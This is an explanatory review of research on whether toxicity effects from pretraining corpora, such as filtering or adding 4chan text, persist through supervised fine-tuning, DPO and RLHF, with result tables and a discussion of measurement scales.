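# Do the effects of pretraining content survive instruction tuning and RLHF?

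## Pretraining, post-training and how to tell whether an effect survives

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. During pretraining, it learns to do this from a corpus of trillions of tokens, much of it from web pages. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. The public uses only the finished assistant, but developers make some of their choices about its behaviour much earlier, when they decide what the corpus will contain and whether to remove insulting, hateful or obscene text.

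Those early choices may not still matter after post-training, which acts on the same behaviour more directly. Whether they do affects the decision to filter toxic text out of the pretraining corpus. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that filtering reduced toxic output but also weakened the models at other tasks. A developer who could get the same reduction from post-training alone would have little reason to filter. If post-training merely hides what the model learned from the corpus, filtering may be worth the weaker performance on other tasks.

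### From raw text to assistant

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually follows more probable. The objective is the same whether or not the text is worth imitating, so the model is trained to predict a thread of insults in the same way as an encyclopaedia entry.

Many developers add a shorter stage, midtraining, at the end of pretraining. It keeps the same objective but uses more mathematics and code, more long documents, and often some material in question-and-answer form. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out that the term has no standard definition. The boundary with post-training has also blurred as developers move instruction data into midtraining.

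At this point the model is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. For example, a base model might continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with similar questions about Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to reply "Paris" instead. It keeps the next-token objective but applies it to example prompts with good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any answer. The language model then writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, developers commonly subtract a penalty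 for straying from the starting model. Training then maximises

expected reward − β × (divergence from the starting model),

where a larger β holds the model closer to where it began.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but uses no reward model. It trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, with the starting model as the reference point. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the answers, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running code against test cases.

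Few developers publish how much data they use at every stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI does so in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which documents a family of fully open models, and the K2 Team of the Institute of Foundation Models does so in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The table gives the figures for a large model from each.

| Stage | Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion parameters | K2-Horizon, 375 billion parameters |
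|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | 15.1 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens, then 100 billion to extend the model to long documents | about 1.9 trillion tokens, long documents included |
| SFT | 45 billion tokens | 330 billion tokens, after reinforcement learning |
| DPO | 200,000 pairs of answers | none described |
| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts | five specialist models, then merged into one |

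SFT thus used less than 1 per cent as many tokens as pretraining for the Olmo model, and about 2 per cent as many for the K2 model. Midtraining's share varies more. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it was roughly a ninth of all the pretraining tokens for Nemotron-4. For Olmo 3 it was under 2 per cent, excluding the long-document stage.

Post-training used to be far smaller. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF, used about 10,000 SFT examples and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Even DeepSeek R1, which made reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards famous, used only about 5 per cent of its compute for post-training, and Lambert expects the share to keep growing. A study of a lightly tuned model from 2022 may therefore be a poor guide to a current one. We also can't tell from token counts which stage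 has more influence on a given behaviour, because post-training comes last and targets behaviour directly.

### Filters and hit rates

A pretraining filter is a rule for deciding which documents stay in the corpus. The crudest kind discards every document that contains a word on a list. The original version of C4, a widely used web corpus, used a public list of obscene words this way. A more precise filter uses a classifier to score each document and discards those that score above a threshold the developer picks. Longpre and colleagues used Perspective API, a tool from the company Jigsaw that scores text from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely), and tried five thresholds between 0.95 and 0.3. They also tried an inverse filter, which discards the least toxic documents.

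The hit rate of a corpus is the share of its documents that contain a listed word or that a classifier flags. It depends on the detector as much as on the corpus, so it is not a direct measure of the share of toxic documents. Lowering a classifier's threshold raises the hit rate on the same corpus. A word list will match a page of medical advice and miss an insult in polite language. Long documents are more likely to contain a listed word than short ones, and a document counts once however many listed words it contains. The classifier Perspective was trained on comments from online forums, and it labels some neutral text as toxic. Longpre and colleagues use "toxic" only to mean that a document triggered the classifier, whether or not a human reader would call it toxic.

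Most filtering does not target toxicity. Rule-based cleaning of web pages for Olmo 3 removed about 85 per cent of roughly 250 billion documents, and a filter on document length accounted for almost half of the removals. Two corpora can therefore both be called "filtered" and contain very different amounts of toxic text.

### Writing toxic text and recognising it

*Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) repeats a common definition of toxicity as language so rude or unreasonable that it would probably drive someone out of a discussion. A model can relate to such language in two quite different ways, which researchers measure separately.

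Toxic generation is the model's own production of toxic text. Testers measure it by giving the model prompts, often ones likely to provoke abuse, and counting how many of its continuations a classifier scores as toxic. Toxicity recognition is the model's ability to identify toxicity in other people's text, which testers measure by checking how often its classifications match existing labels on a set of passages. Content moderation needs a model that is good at recognition and also writes no abuse itself.

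How often a model generates toxic text is weak evidence of how well it identifies such text, and vice versa. A model that has seen few slurs may seldom write one and may also fail to identify one. After post-training, a model may refuse to write abuse and still identify it accurately, because a refusal reflects a behavioral tendency rather than a lack of knowledge. Using the same classifier to filter the corpus and score the output, as Longpre and colleagues did with Perspective, further complicates the measurement of toxic generation, because abuse that the classifier misses in the corpus may also go uncounted in the output.

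### The comparison the question needs

Telling what a corpus contributed to a finished assistant requires a model to compare it with. The cleanest design uses two corpora that differ only in the text of interest, for example, one with toxic documents and one without. Researchers pretrain a model on each, measure the behaviour of both, put both through identical post-training, and measure them again. The corpus effect is the difference in behaviour between the two models. Comparing that difference before and after post-training shows how much of the effect survives.

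*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) illustrates the design, though for a different purpose. The study has a control model and a treated model, whose training text contains extra injected documents. Both go through SFT, DPO and two rounds of reinforcement learning with the same settings.

Several things can distort the comparison. Filtering out toxic text shrinks the corpus, so the filtered model may train on fewer tokens unless the researchers replace what they removed. Two training runs on the same corpus also won't produce exactly the same model, so part of any difference may be due to chance. In reinforcement learning, each model learns from answers it has generated, so two models can have different training material even under identical settings. Finally, a tuned model may refuse a prompt that a base model would continue. A change in the corpus effect after tuning can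 then come partly from a change in what the test measures, which is a reason to compare the two models in each pair under the same prompt format.

Four terms describe the main outcomes. The rates in the table are invented. The first rate in each pair is for the model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

| Outcome | Base models | Tuned models, ordinary test | Tuned models, harder test or further training |
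|---|---|---|---|
| Override | 40%, 20% | 3%, 3% | 3%, 3% |
| Masking | 40%, 20% | 3%, 3% | 15%, 8% |
| Amplification | 10%, 8% | 12%, 4% | not needed |
| Reversal | 40%, 20% | 2%, 4% | not needed |

Override means the corpus effect is gone after post-training on every test applied. Masking means the effect is absent on ordinary tests but returns under another test or after further training. Amplification means the effect is larger after post-training than before. Reversal means it has changed sign, so the model that did worse before post-training does better after it. None of these terms covers the simplest possibility, that the effect survives at the same size or somewhat weaker.

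Override and masking look identical in the third column, so the reliability of a finding of override depends on the range of tests used. If even one new test detects the effect, the finding changes to masking.

### Percentage points or odds

Suppose the base model trained on the unfiltered corpus produces toxic text on 40 per cent of test prompts and the other base model does so on 20 per cent, and that identical post-training lowers these rates to 4 per cent and 2 per cent. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2, but the first model is still twice as likely as the second to produce toxic text.

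A third measure uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The odds ratio is (0.40/0.60) ÷ (0.20/0.80), or 2.67, for the base models and (0.04/0.96) ÷ (0.02/0.98), or about 2.04, for the tuned models. The corpus effect weakened moderately on this scale because post-training cut the odds of toxic text sixteenfold for the model that started at 40% and about twelvefold for the one that started at 20%.

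So the same four numbers support "almost gone", "unchanged" and "somewhat weaker". Epidemiologists face this problem when they ask whether a treatment works equally well in two groups of patients. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives the reverse of the example above, in which a treatment raises an outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in the other. The difference is five in both groups, but the ratio is 2 in the first and 1.33 in the second. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that if both factors influence the outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of the two scales, differences or ratios. Where corpus and post-training both affect toxicity, a claim that post-training left the corpus effect unchanged is therefore incomplete unless the scale is specified.

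Percentage points measure the harm that users would meet. Over a million prompts like those in the test, the unfiltered corpus would add 200,000 toxic outputs before post-training and 20,000 after it. The odds ratio is better suited to asking whether the corpus still affects the model's behaviour, because it does not shrink merely because both rates approach zero. It also gives the same answer whether one counts toxic or harmless outputs. The plain ratio of rates does not. For harmless outputs, it goes from 60/80, or 0.75, to 96/98, or 0.98, which makes the effect look almost gone. However, the odds ratio becomes erratic when toxic outputs are very rare, since one or two extra cases can double it. If a study reports all four rates and the number of prompts, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

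Some verdicts are the same on any scale. If the tuned models have equal rates, the effect is zero, and if their order has flipped, the effect has reversed. But whether tuning has amplified an effect can depend on the scale. If the base rates are 10 and 5 per cent and the tuned rates are 4 and 1 per cent, the difference shrinks from 5 to 3 percentage points, while the odds ratio rises from 2.1 to 4.1.

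None of these measures depends only on the overall level of bad behaviour, which is the figure most likely to mislead. If post-training brings the unfiltered model from 40 per cent down to 4, it has plainly worked, but finding out whether the corpus effect survives requires testing the filtered model too. If the filtered model is at 4 per cent, there is no corpus effect on that test; at 2 per cent, the effect persists; and at 6 per cent, it has reversed.

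Surviving effects are also harder to detect when rates are low. With 100 independent prompts per model, a gap between 40 and 20 per cent is about three times its standard error, the typical size of chance variation, so researchers would rarely miss it. A gap between 4 and 2 per cent is smaller than its standard error, and detecting it as reliably would take about 1,450 prompts per model. A small test that finds no difference between two well-behaved assistants is therefore close to no evidence that the corpus effect has gone.

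## Toxicity filters tested before alignment training

In early studies of toxic pretraining text, researchers measured how a corpus affected base models, and sometimes models fine-tuned for a single task, but they did not follow those models through instruction tuning or RLHF. The largest of these studies, by Longpre and colleagues, introduced the idea that filtering toxic text involves a trade-off, because a model pretrained on less of it writes less abuse but is also worse at recognising abuse.

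### Forgetting toxic text, or never seeing it

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, asked whether a language model can ever fully forget the toxic text in its pretraining corpus. They collected about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages and had each model write 25 continuations for each. A model failed on a prompt if Perspective gave at least one of the 25 a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, failed on 88 per cent of toxic prompts and 48 per cent of non-toxic ones. Further training on non-toxic web documents lowered these rates to 59 and 23 per cent. The researchers suggested that the model might have memorised toxic text, or that toxic examples stand out more in training and are harder to unlearn.

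The remaining toxicity is weak evidence for either explanation because the experiment had no comparison model that had never seen toxic text. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) came close to providing one by pretraining 1.4-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 that excluded documents Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The mildest filter kept 85 per cent of the documents, and its model failed on 63 per cent of toxic prompts and 28 per cent of non-toxic ones. Those rates are roughly the same as GPT-2's after its further training, though the two studies used different models and corpora. The strictest filter kept only 22 per cent of the documents, and its model still failed on 41 and 17 per cent. A model can evidently write toxic text this often even when its pretraining data contains no high-scoring documents.

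*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021) compared two models with 355 million parameters, one trained from scratch on a filtered corpus and the other fine-tuned on that corpus after ordinary pretraining. Both wrote less toxic text than models trained only on unfiltered text. The filter discarded a document if a language model rated a hateful phrase, such as a white supremacist slogan, as a likely continuation. However, human reviewers judged 83 per cent of a sample of the flagged documents to be harmless.

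Toxicity classifiers often flag harmless text that mentions a minority group or uses a minority dialect, so a filter removes too much of it. The model that Welbl and colleagues trained predicted text about male and female actors equally well before filtering, but did worse on text about women afterward. Its predictions also worsened more for tweets in African-American English, which it already predicted less well, than for tweets in White-aligned English.

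Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with methods applied after pretraining. One method, which steers GPT-2's internal states away from toxicity as it generates text, multiplied perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority identities. They tested no pretraining filters, so their results show that the problem comes from biased toxicity labels and is not limited to corpus filtering.

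### The trade-off in 1.5-billion-parameter models

Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one feature of the corpus at a time. They started from two corpora: C4 without its usual word-list filter, and the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including web pages, books, scientific papers and code. They applied the five Perspective thresholds and the word list to both corpora, and the inverse filter only to C4.

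The study measured toxic generation with the prompts and the 25-continuation test from *RealToxicityPrompts*. It also sampled 50 model responses to each of a set of prompts about gender, race and religion, and calculated the average share that Perspective scored as toxic.

To test recognition, the researchers fine-tuned each model separately on three labelled datasets of offensive or hateful text, then tested it on passages it had not seen. The datasets were Social Bias Frames, Toxigen and DynaHate, which supplied two test sets. The score, AUC, is the probability, as a percentage, that a model rates a randomly chosen toxic passage above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100.

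The table shows the results for C4. Recognition is the average over the four test sets, and the figures in brackets are changes in points from the unfiltered corpus. The last column gives the study's own summary scores, which are average percentage changes, not points.

| Filter on C4 | Corpus kept | Recognition (AUC) | Failures on toxic prompts | Failures on non-toxic prompts | Summary scores: recognition, generation |
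|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse: removes scores below 0.06 | 92.2% | 90.1 (+1.2) | 87.8% (+3.2) | 49.6% (+7.8) | +1.4, +15.6 |
| None | 100% | 88.9 | 84.6% | 41.8% | 0, 0 |
| Removes scores above 0.95 | 97.7% | 88.3 (−0.6) | 84.3% (−0.3) | 41.9% (+0.1) | −0.7, 0.0 |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | 88.1 (−0.8) | 81.1% (−3.5) | 40.3% (−1.5) | −0.9, −9.0 |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | 87.5 (−1.4) | 71.3% (−13.3) | 34.8% (−7.0) | −1.6, −23.8 |
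| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | 87.3 (−1.6) | 65.2% (−19.4) | 30.0% (−11.8) | −1.8, −35.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | 84.3 (−4.6) | 55.0% (−29.6) | 19.8% (−22.0) | −5.2, −52.1 |
| Word list | 78.6% | 87.3 (−1.6) | 74.7% (−9.9) | 31.8% (−10.0) | −1.8, −25.6 |

Stricter filtering substantially reduced how often models generated toxic text and slightly reduced their ability to recognise it. At the strictest threshold, the share of non-toxic prompts that produced at least one toxic response in 25 attempts more than halved. This measure gives much higher rates than the share of single responses that are toxic. The researchers measured that second share on the prompts about gender, race and religion, where it fell from 3.9 to 1.2 per cent.

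The loss in recognition looks larger when counted in errors. The model trained on unfiltered C4 ranked about 11 per cent of pairs wrongly, compared with almost 16 per cent for the most heavily filtered model, an increase of two-fifths. Most of the increase came from DynaHate, a set of examples built to fool classifiers. Scores fell by 6.9 and 8.6 points on its two test sets, but by 1.8 on Social Bias Frames and 0.9 on Toxigen. Heavy filtering therefore seems to harm recognition most on difficult cases.

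On the Pile, filtering at the same threshold of 0.3 lowered recognition by 2.4 points and reduced failures by 10.4 points on toxic prompts and 13.0 on non-toxic ones. These effects were in the same direction as on C4 but about half the size or less, except for failures on non-toxic prompts. The word list reduced failures on toxic prompts more than any classifier threshold did on the Pile, but on C4 it reduced them only half as much as the 0.5 threshold did, while matching that threshold on recognition.

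Filtering also affected performance on question answering, which the researchers measured after fine-tuning each model on a set of questions. The average fell by 2.7 per cent at the 0.3 threshold and rose by 1.7 per cent with the inverse filter.

### Two results from two different stages

Longpre and colleagues measured the models' recognition of toxicity after fine-tuning and their generation of toxic text before any fine-tuning. They measured neither side of this trade-off after instruction tuning or RLHF.

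The recognition experiment is a demanding test of whether a corpus effect survives fine-tuning, because the models were fine-tuned on the same skill they were tested on. Fine-tuning ran for 10,000 steps of 128 labelled examples, or about 1.3 million examples counting repeats, and the heavily filtered models still did not catch up. Supervised training can therefore leave a corpus effect in place even when it targets the affected ability.

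However, the study has no recognition scores from before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how fine-tuning changed the gap, if at all. Welbl and colleagues left their language models unchanged and trained a small toxicity classifier on the models' internal representations. The strictest corpus filter lowered this classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.78 to 0.73. The deficit therefore seems to exist already in the base model, but the two studies used different filters and scores, so the sizes of their gaps can't be meaningfully compared.

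The fine-tuned models were also classifiers, not assistants. Instruction tuning covers many tasks but includes little or no labelled toxicity data, so it might do less than this fine-tuning did to repair poor recognition of toxicity, or its breadth might help in ways that training on a single dataset cannot.

The generation results cover only base models. The 22-point fall on non-toxic prompts shows that the corpus affects what a base model writes, but not how much of that difference would remain after post-training. Longpre and colleagues wrote that finetuning could not easily erase the effects of pretraining choices. Their evidence supports this for recognition and question answering, but they did not test it for toxic generation.

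In this early work, the closest thing to a before-and-after test of generation used an output filter instead of further training. Welbl and colleagues had their models write up to four continuations and used a separate classifier to choose an acceptable one. Without the output filter, the model trained on unfiltered C4 failed on 87 per cent of toxic prompts, and the model trained on the most heavily filtered data failed on 41 per cent. With the output filter, those rates fell to 31 and 8 per cent. The gap halved from 46 points to 23 and the odds ratio fell from 9.6 to 5.2, so the corpus effect weakened but was still large. This is only suggestive for post-training, because an output filter selects from what the model already writes, whereas post-training changes the model.

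### Dataset age as a parallel case

In the same study, Longpre and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning removes the effect of a pretraining corpus's age. They pretrained four models on versions of C4 collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They fine-tuned each one on five tasks with dated training and test data, such as identifying which publication an article came from or the political affiliation of a tweet's author. They then tested every combination of pretraining year, fine-tuning year and test year.

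When the fine-tuning data was a year older or newer than the test data, performance fell by an average of about 2.8 points. When the pretraining corpus was a year older or newer, performance fell by an average of about 0.4 points, even though the models had been fully fine-tuned on the task. A year's mismatch therefore had about seven times as much effect in fine-tuning as in pretraining, but fine-tuning did not cancel the effect of the pretraining corpus.

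Four models were fine-tuned to identify the source of news articles from 2016 and tested on other articles from 2016, so the fine-tuning data matched the test year. The model pretrained on the 2016 corpus scored 89.6 per cent, while those pretrained on the 2013, 2019 and 2022 corpora scored 87.6, 84.8 and 86.1 per cent. The scores don't decline smoothly with distance from 2016, and each comes from a single pretraining run. Averaged over all the combinations, though, pretraining mismatch lowered scores on each of the five tasks, by 0.2 to 0.7 points per year of mismatch.

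The penalty was close to zero, at 0.08 points a year, in models with 20 million parameters. Longpre and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to use subtle signs of when a text was written. If so, studies of very small models could miss corpus effects that matter in larger ones, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Dataset age and toxicity recognition both concern what a model knows or can do, whereas toxic generation is at least partly a behavioral tendency, which is what post-training targets. The persistence of the age effect therefore makes it more plausible that recognition deficits last, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a base model's tendency to write abuse would also last.

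### How well the trade-off holds up

Because Perspective both filtered the corpus and scored the output, the drop in toxic output may partly reflect the classifier's blind spots. But filters that don't rely on Perspective also reduced measured toxicity, which suggests that blind spots are not the whole explanation. The word list reduced failures on non-toxic prompts by 10 points on C4 and 11 on the Pile. Ngo and colleagues' filter also lowered Perspective's scores for model output, although Perspective would not have flagged most of the documents that the filter removed.

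Human raters in the study by Welbl and colleagues also found less toxicity in the output of filtered models, but their judgements cast doubt on the exact rates. After the researchers applied strong measures against toxicity, most of the continuations that Perspective scored as very likely toxic were false positives. Among the most heavily filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30 per cent contained the word "gay". The measured toxicity of a heavily filtered model may thus be largely classifier error, and small differences between two such models mean little. Recognition scores don't have this problem, because the correct answers came from the labelled datasets, not Perspective.

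Another possible explanation for the recognition loss is that filtering left less varied text to learn from. The strictest filter cut C4 from 226 billion tokens to 137 billion. Longpre and colleagues list a single pretraining schedule, which works out at about 185 billion tokens. If every model followed it, all of them trained on the same amount of text, and the most heavily filtered model repeated about a third of its corpus.

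Loss of variety does not explain the pattern either. Removing all code and mathematics from the Pile raised recognition by 0.2 points, while filtering it for toxicity at a threshold of 0.5 lowered recognition by 1.4 points, though each left 81 per cent of the corpus. On C4, a filter for document quality removed more than half the corpus, and recognition rose by about 1.5 points. The kind of text removed evidently matters more than the amount. The study did not include a model trained on a randomly thinned corpus, which would have settled the point.

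Chance is harder to rule out, because the researchers were able to do only one pretraining run per corpus. Their results list unfiltered C4 twice, once as the baseline for toxicity filters and once for quality filters, and the two sets of scores differ by up to 1.9 points on a single recognition test. Some of the finer claims therefore depend on which baseline is used. On Social Bias Frames, for example, the inverse filter gained 2.0 points over one baseline and only 0.1 over the other. Averaged over all four tests, the two baselines differ by only about 0.1 points.

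Average recognition fell at every step from no filter to the strictest threshold on both corpora. This order is better evidence of filtering's effect than any single score, because if filtering did nothing, six models would fall in that order by chance only once in 720 times on each corpus. The sharp drop between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3 on C4 is less certain, since it depends on one model and has no equivalent on the Pile.

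The generation result also has an independent replication. One of the filters that Welbl and colleagues used kept 57 per cent of C4, close to the 61 per cent kept by the strictest filter in the later study. Welbl and colleagues' model failed on 56 per cent of toxic prompts and 20 per cent of non-toxic ones, compared with 55 and 19.8 per cent for the later model. The agreement is more impressive because the two teams used different architectures and slightly different versions of C4.

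The effect of quality filtering is harder to explain. Longpre and colleagues used a classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and selected websites. Discarding low-quality documents from C4 raised failures on non-toxic prompts by 2 to 4 points, depending on the threshold. One possible reason is that documents with high toxicity scores also tend to have high quality scores, partly because books contain strong language and sexual content. But discarding the highest-quality documents also raised failures, by 2.5 points. Since opposite filters had similar effects, the unfiltered model may have scored low by chance. Changes of this size in toxic generation are therefore weak evidence, but the falls of 12 to 30 points at the two strictest toxicity thresholds on C4 are much larger.

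Even for a base model, the share of documents flagged as toxic is an unreliable guide to how often the model produces toxic output. The inverse filter removed the least toxic 8 per cent of C4, which made the remaining documents, including the toxic ones, only about 8 per cent more common, but failures on non-toxic prompts rose from 41.8 to 49.6 per cent. Removing every document that scored above 0.95 left the rate almost unchanged, at 41.9 per cent.

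Recognition also depended little on where the toxic text came from. Books in the Pile have 3.5 times the average toxicity score, but removing them lowered recognition by only 1.1 points. Removing pages linked from Reddit lowered it by 1.3 points, and removing the general web crawl, which makes up 27 per cent of the corpus, lowered it by 1.7. Removing any of the other six groups of sources changed the average recognition score by no more than 0.4 points. Models may learn to recognise abuse from many kinds of text, so no single source is essential. Or each source may contribute a good deal, with fine-tuning making up most of the loss when it is removed. Measuring recognition before fine-tuning would distinguish these explanations.

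The size of the trade-off depends heavily on the filtering threshold. Filtering C4 at 0.7 reduced failures on toxic prompts by 13 points and toxicity recognition by 1.4 points, which many developers might accept. Longpre and colleagues still recommended using pretraining to strengthen recognition and leaving toxic generation to later methods such as instruction tuning. This advice depends on a model pretrained on more toxic text being at least as responsive to those methods as a filtered one. Later researchers tested that assumption by putting such models through alignment training.

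## Toxic text added in pretraining, then alignment training

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether post-training can reduce the toxicity of a model pretrained on a lot of toxic text. They pretrained models on corpora with different amounts of toxic text, then applied SFT and DPO. The models pretrained with toxic text generated more toxic output than the models pretrained without it before post-training, but less afterward.

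### Six mixtures of C4 and 4chan

Li and colleagues trained the models from scratch, using the architecture of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The clean data came from C4, and the toxic data from a collection of posts on 4chan, an anonymous forum. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), which uses the same collection, describes it as 4 million discussions from the board /pol/, which is notorious for racist, sexist and obscene posts.

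Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 constant and added 4chan text in steps of five percentage points, from 0 to 25 per cent. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds. Because the amount of C4 was constant, differences between the models can't come from a loss of clean text, a common problem in filtering studies. However, adding toxic text also increased the total amount of training text, from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. In a check with equal token counts, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, stayed between 31.2 and 32.8 per cent, but Li and colleagues reported no such check for toxicity.

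### Entanglement and the Welch bound

The proposed explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. At each step, a language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers often find that a concept, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A model probably has many more features than there are numbers in each list, so some directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. If two directions overlap, suppressing one feature also disturbs the other.

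Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on little toxic text stores toxicity in a direction that overlaps heavily with those of unrelated, more common concepts. Suppressing toxicity would then damage the model's other abilities. Training on more toxic text would make the toxicity direction more distinct, so later methods could suppress toxicity with less damage to those abilities.

They measure the overlap as entanglement. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, written as a vector of length 1, its entanglement is

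Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j.

The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. Entanglement is therefore the largest absolute cosine between one feature's direction and any other's. It is 0 if the feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if another feature lies along the same line. The definition uses the absolute value because opposite directions interfere as much as identical ones.

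With N features in M dimensions, where N is greater than M, some overlap is unavoidable. The Welch bound gives the minimum for the most entangled feature:

largest Eᵢ ≥ √[(N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)].

The bound holds because the largest squared cosine between two different directions can't be smaller than the average over all such pairs. Over all ordered pairs of directions, including each direction paired with itself, the squared cosines add up to at least N²/M. The N self-pairs contribute exactly N. Subtracting this N and dividing by the remaining N(N − 1) pairs gives an average of at least (N − M) / ((N − 1) × M).

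For 12 features in 4 dimensions, the expression under the root is 8/44, or 0.18, so the bound is 0.43. An individual feature can have lower entanglement than this, but that leaves less room for the rest. If one of the 12 had a dimension to itself, its entanglement would be 0, but the other 11 would have to share three dimensions, and their bound would rise to √(8/30), or 0.52. The explanation Li and colleagues propose requires something like this, with frequent features getting more of the available space.

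A test of the idea used tiny transformers (the type of network behind language models) with four-dimensional activations. The training data came from three repeating patterns with four states each, which makes 12 features. One pattern was rarer than the other two, with ten models trained at each level of rarity. The rare pattern's features were more entangled than the others, but their entanglement fell sharply towards the others' average as the pattern's share of the data grew. Typical entanglement values were around 0.8, far above the theoretical minimum.

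### What the probes found

Li and colleagues measured how easily a probe, a simple linear classifier, could detect toxicity from the Olmo models' activations. They did this instead of measuring entanglement because nobody can list all the features of a billion-parameter model. The passages came from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about 13 demographic groups, with human annotations as the correct labels. They trained one probe for each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another.

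Average probe accuracy was higher in the model with 25 per cent 4chan text than in the one with none (p = 0.0002; 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, 0.67 to 1.18 points). The average gain was small, but the model with 4chan text also had more heads with very high accuracy, which matter for some methods of control. Li and colleagues also looked up the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the toxicity direction in each model. About 6 were toxic in the C4-only model and about 11 in the model with 4chan text.

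A direction can separate toxic from harmless passages very well and still overlap with other directions, such as the one for any mention of a minority group, so high probe accuracy doesn't establish low entanglement. The claim that toxicity is less entangled in the larger models is therefore extrapolated from the tiny ones.

The next step in the argument, that separable concepts are easier to control, has better evidence. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found that simple measures of how well a concept's examples separate are strongly correlated with how well one can steer a model by shifting its activations. The correlation held after they controlled for layer and dataset. But SFT and DPO change a model's weights instead, and they may not benefit from separability in the same way.

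### Toxicity after SFT and DPO

Li and colleagues sampled 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts and scored the toxicity of the continuations with Perspective. Their scores range from 0 to 100 and aren't comparable with the failure rates in earlier studies. They used general instructions and some code for SFT, and UltraFeedback, a general set of preference pairs, for DPO. It is unclear from the paper whether DPO started from the base models or the SFT models.

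The table gives the scores. For base models, the paper lists exact figures only at 0 and 10 per cent 4chan text, but its graph shows ToxiGen scores rising as that share increases up to 20 per cent.

| 4chan share | ToxiGen: base | ToxiGen: SFT | ToxiGen: DPO | RealToxicityPrompts: base | RealToxicityPrompts: SFT | RealToxicityPrompts: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.4 | 39.3 | 38.9 | 31.2 | 28.0 | 29.7 |
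| 5% | not listed | 38.4 | 33.9 | not listed | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 49.5 | 37.6 | 27.5 | 46.1 | 25.8 | 13.0 |
| 15% | not listed | 37.5 | 26.9 | not listed | 25.8 | 13.2 |
| 20% | not listed | 38.2 | 29.3 | not listed | 26.4 | 16.0 |

The effect of adding 4chan text to pretraining reversed after alignment training. On ToxiGen, the base model trained with 10 per cent 4chan text was 8.1 points more toxic than the clean model, but it was 1.7 points less toxic after SFT and 11.4 points less toxic after DPO. On RealToxicityPrompts, it was 14.9 points more toxic before alignment training, 2.2 points less toxic after SFT and 16.7 points less toxic after DPO.

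The SFT reversal is small enough to be doubtful. All eight SFT scores for models with 4chan text are lower than the clean model's score on the same prompts, but the four comparisons on each set of prompts share the same clean baseline, so one clean score that was high by chance would produce all four differences. A cautious reader might conclude only that SFT removed the corpus effect, not that it reversed it. The gaps after DPO are much harder to attribute to chance.

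Adding more toxic text reduced toxicity only up to a point. After DPO, toxicity on ToxiGen was lowest in the model pretrained with 15 per cent toxic text, and toxicity on *RealToxicityPrompts* was lowest at 10 per cent. At 20 per cent, toxicity was about 3 points above its lowest score, though still below the clean model's by about 10 points on ToxiGen and 14 on *RealToxicityPrompts*. General ability suffered little. At 10 per cent, the loss on ordinary web text (a measure of prediction error) was 2.73 after DPO, compared with 2.71 for the clean model.

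DPO lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score only from 41.4 to 38.9, perhaps because the tuning data didn't focus on toxicity. A developer who wanted a polite assistant would add examples that target abusive language, and those might bring both models' scores close to zero. The experiment doesn't show whether toxic pretraining would still give an advantage then.

### Prompting and steering

Much of the paper's evidence comes from two methods that change no weights, though Li and colleagues also call them post-training. The first is prompting the model to be respectful and unbiased. This lowered the ToxiGen score from 49.5 to 29.1 for the model with 10 per cent 4chan text, and from 41.4 to 32.1 for the clean model.

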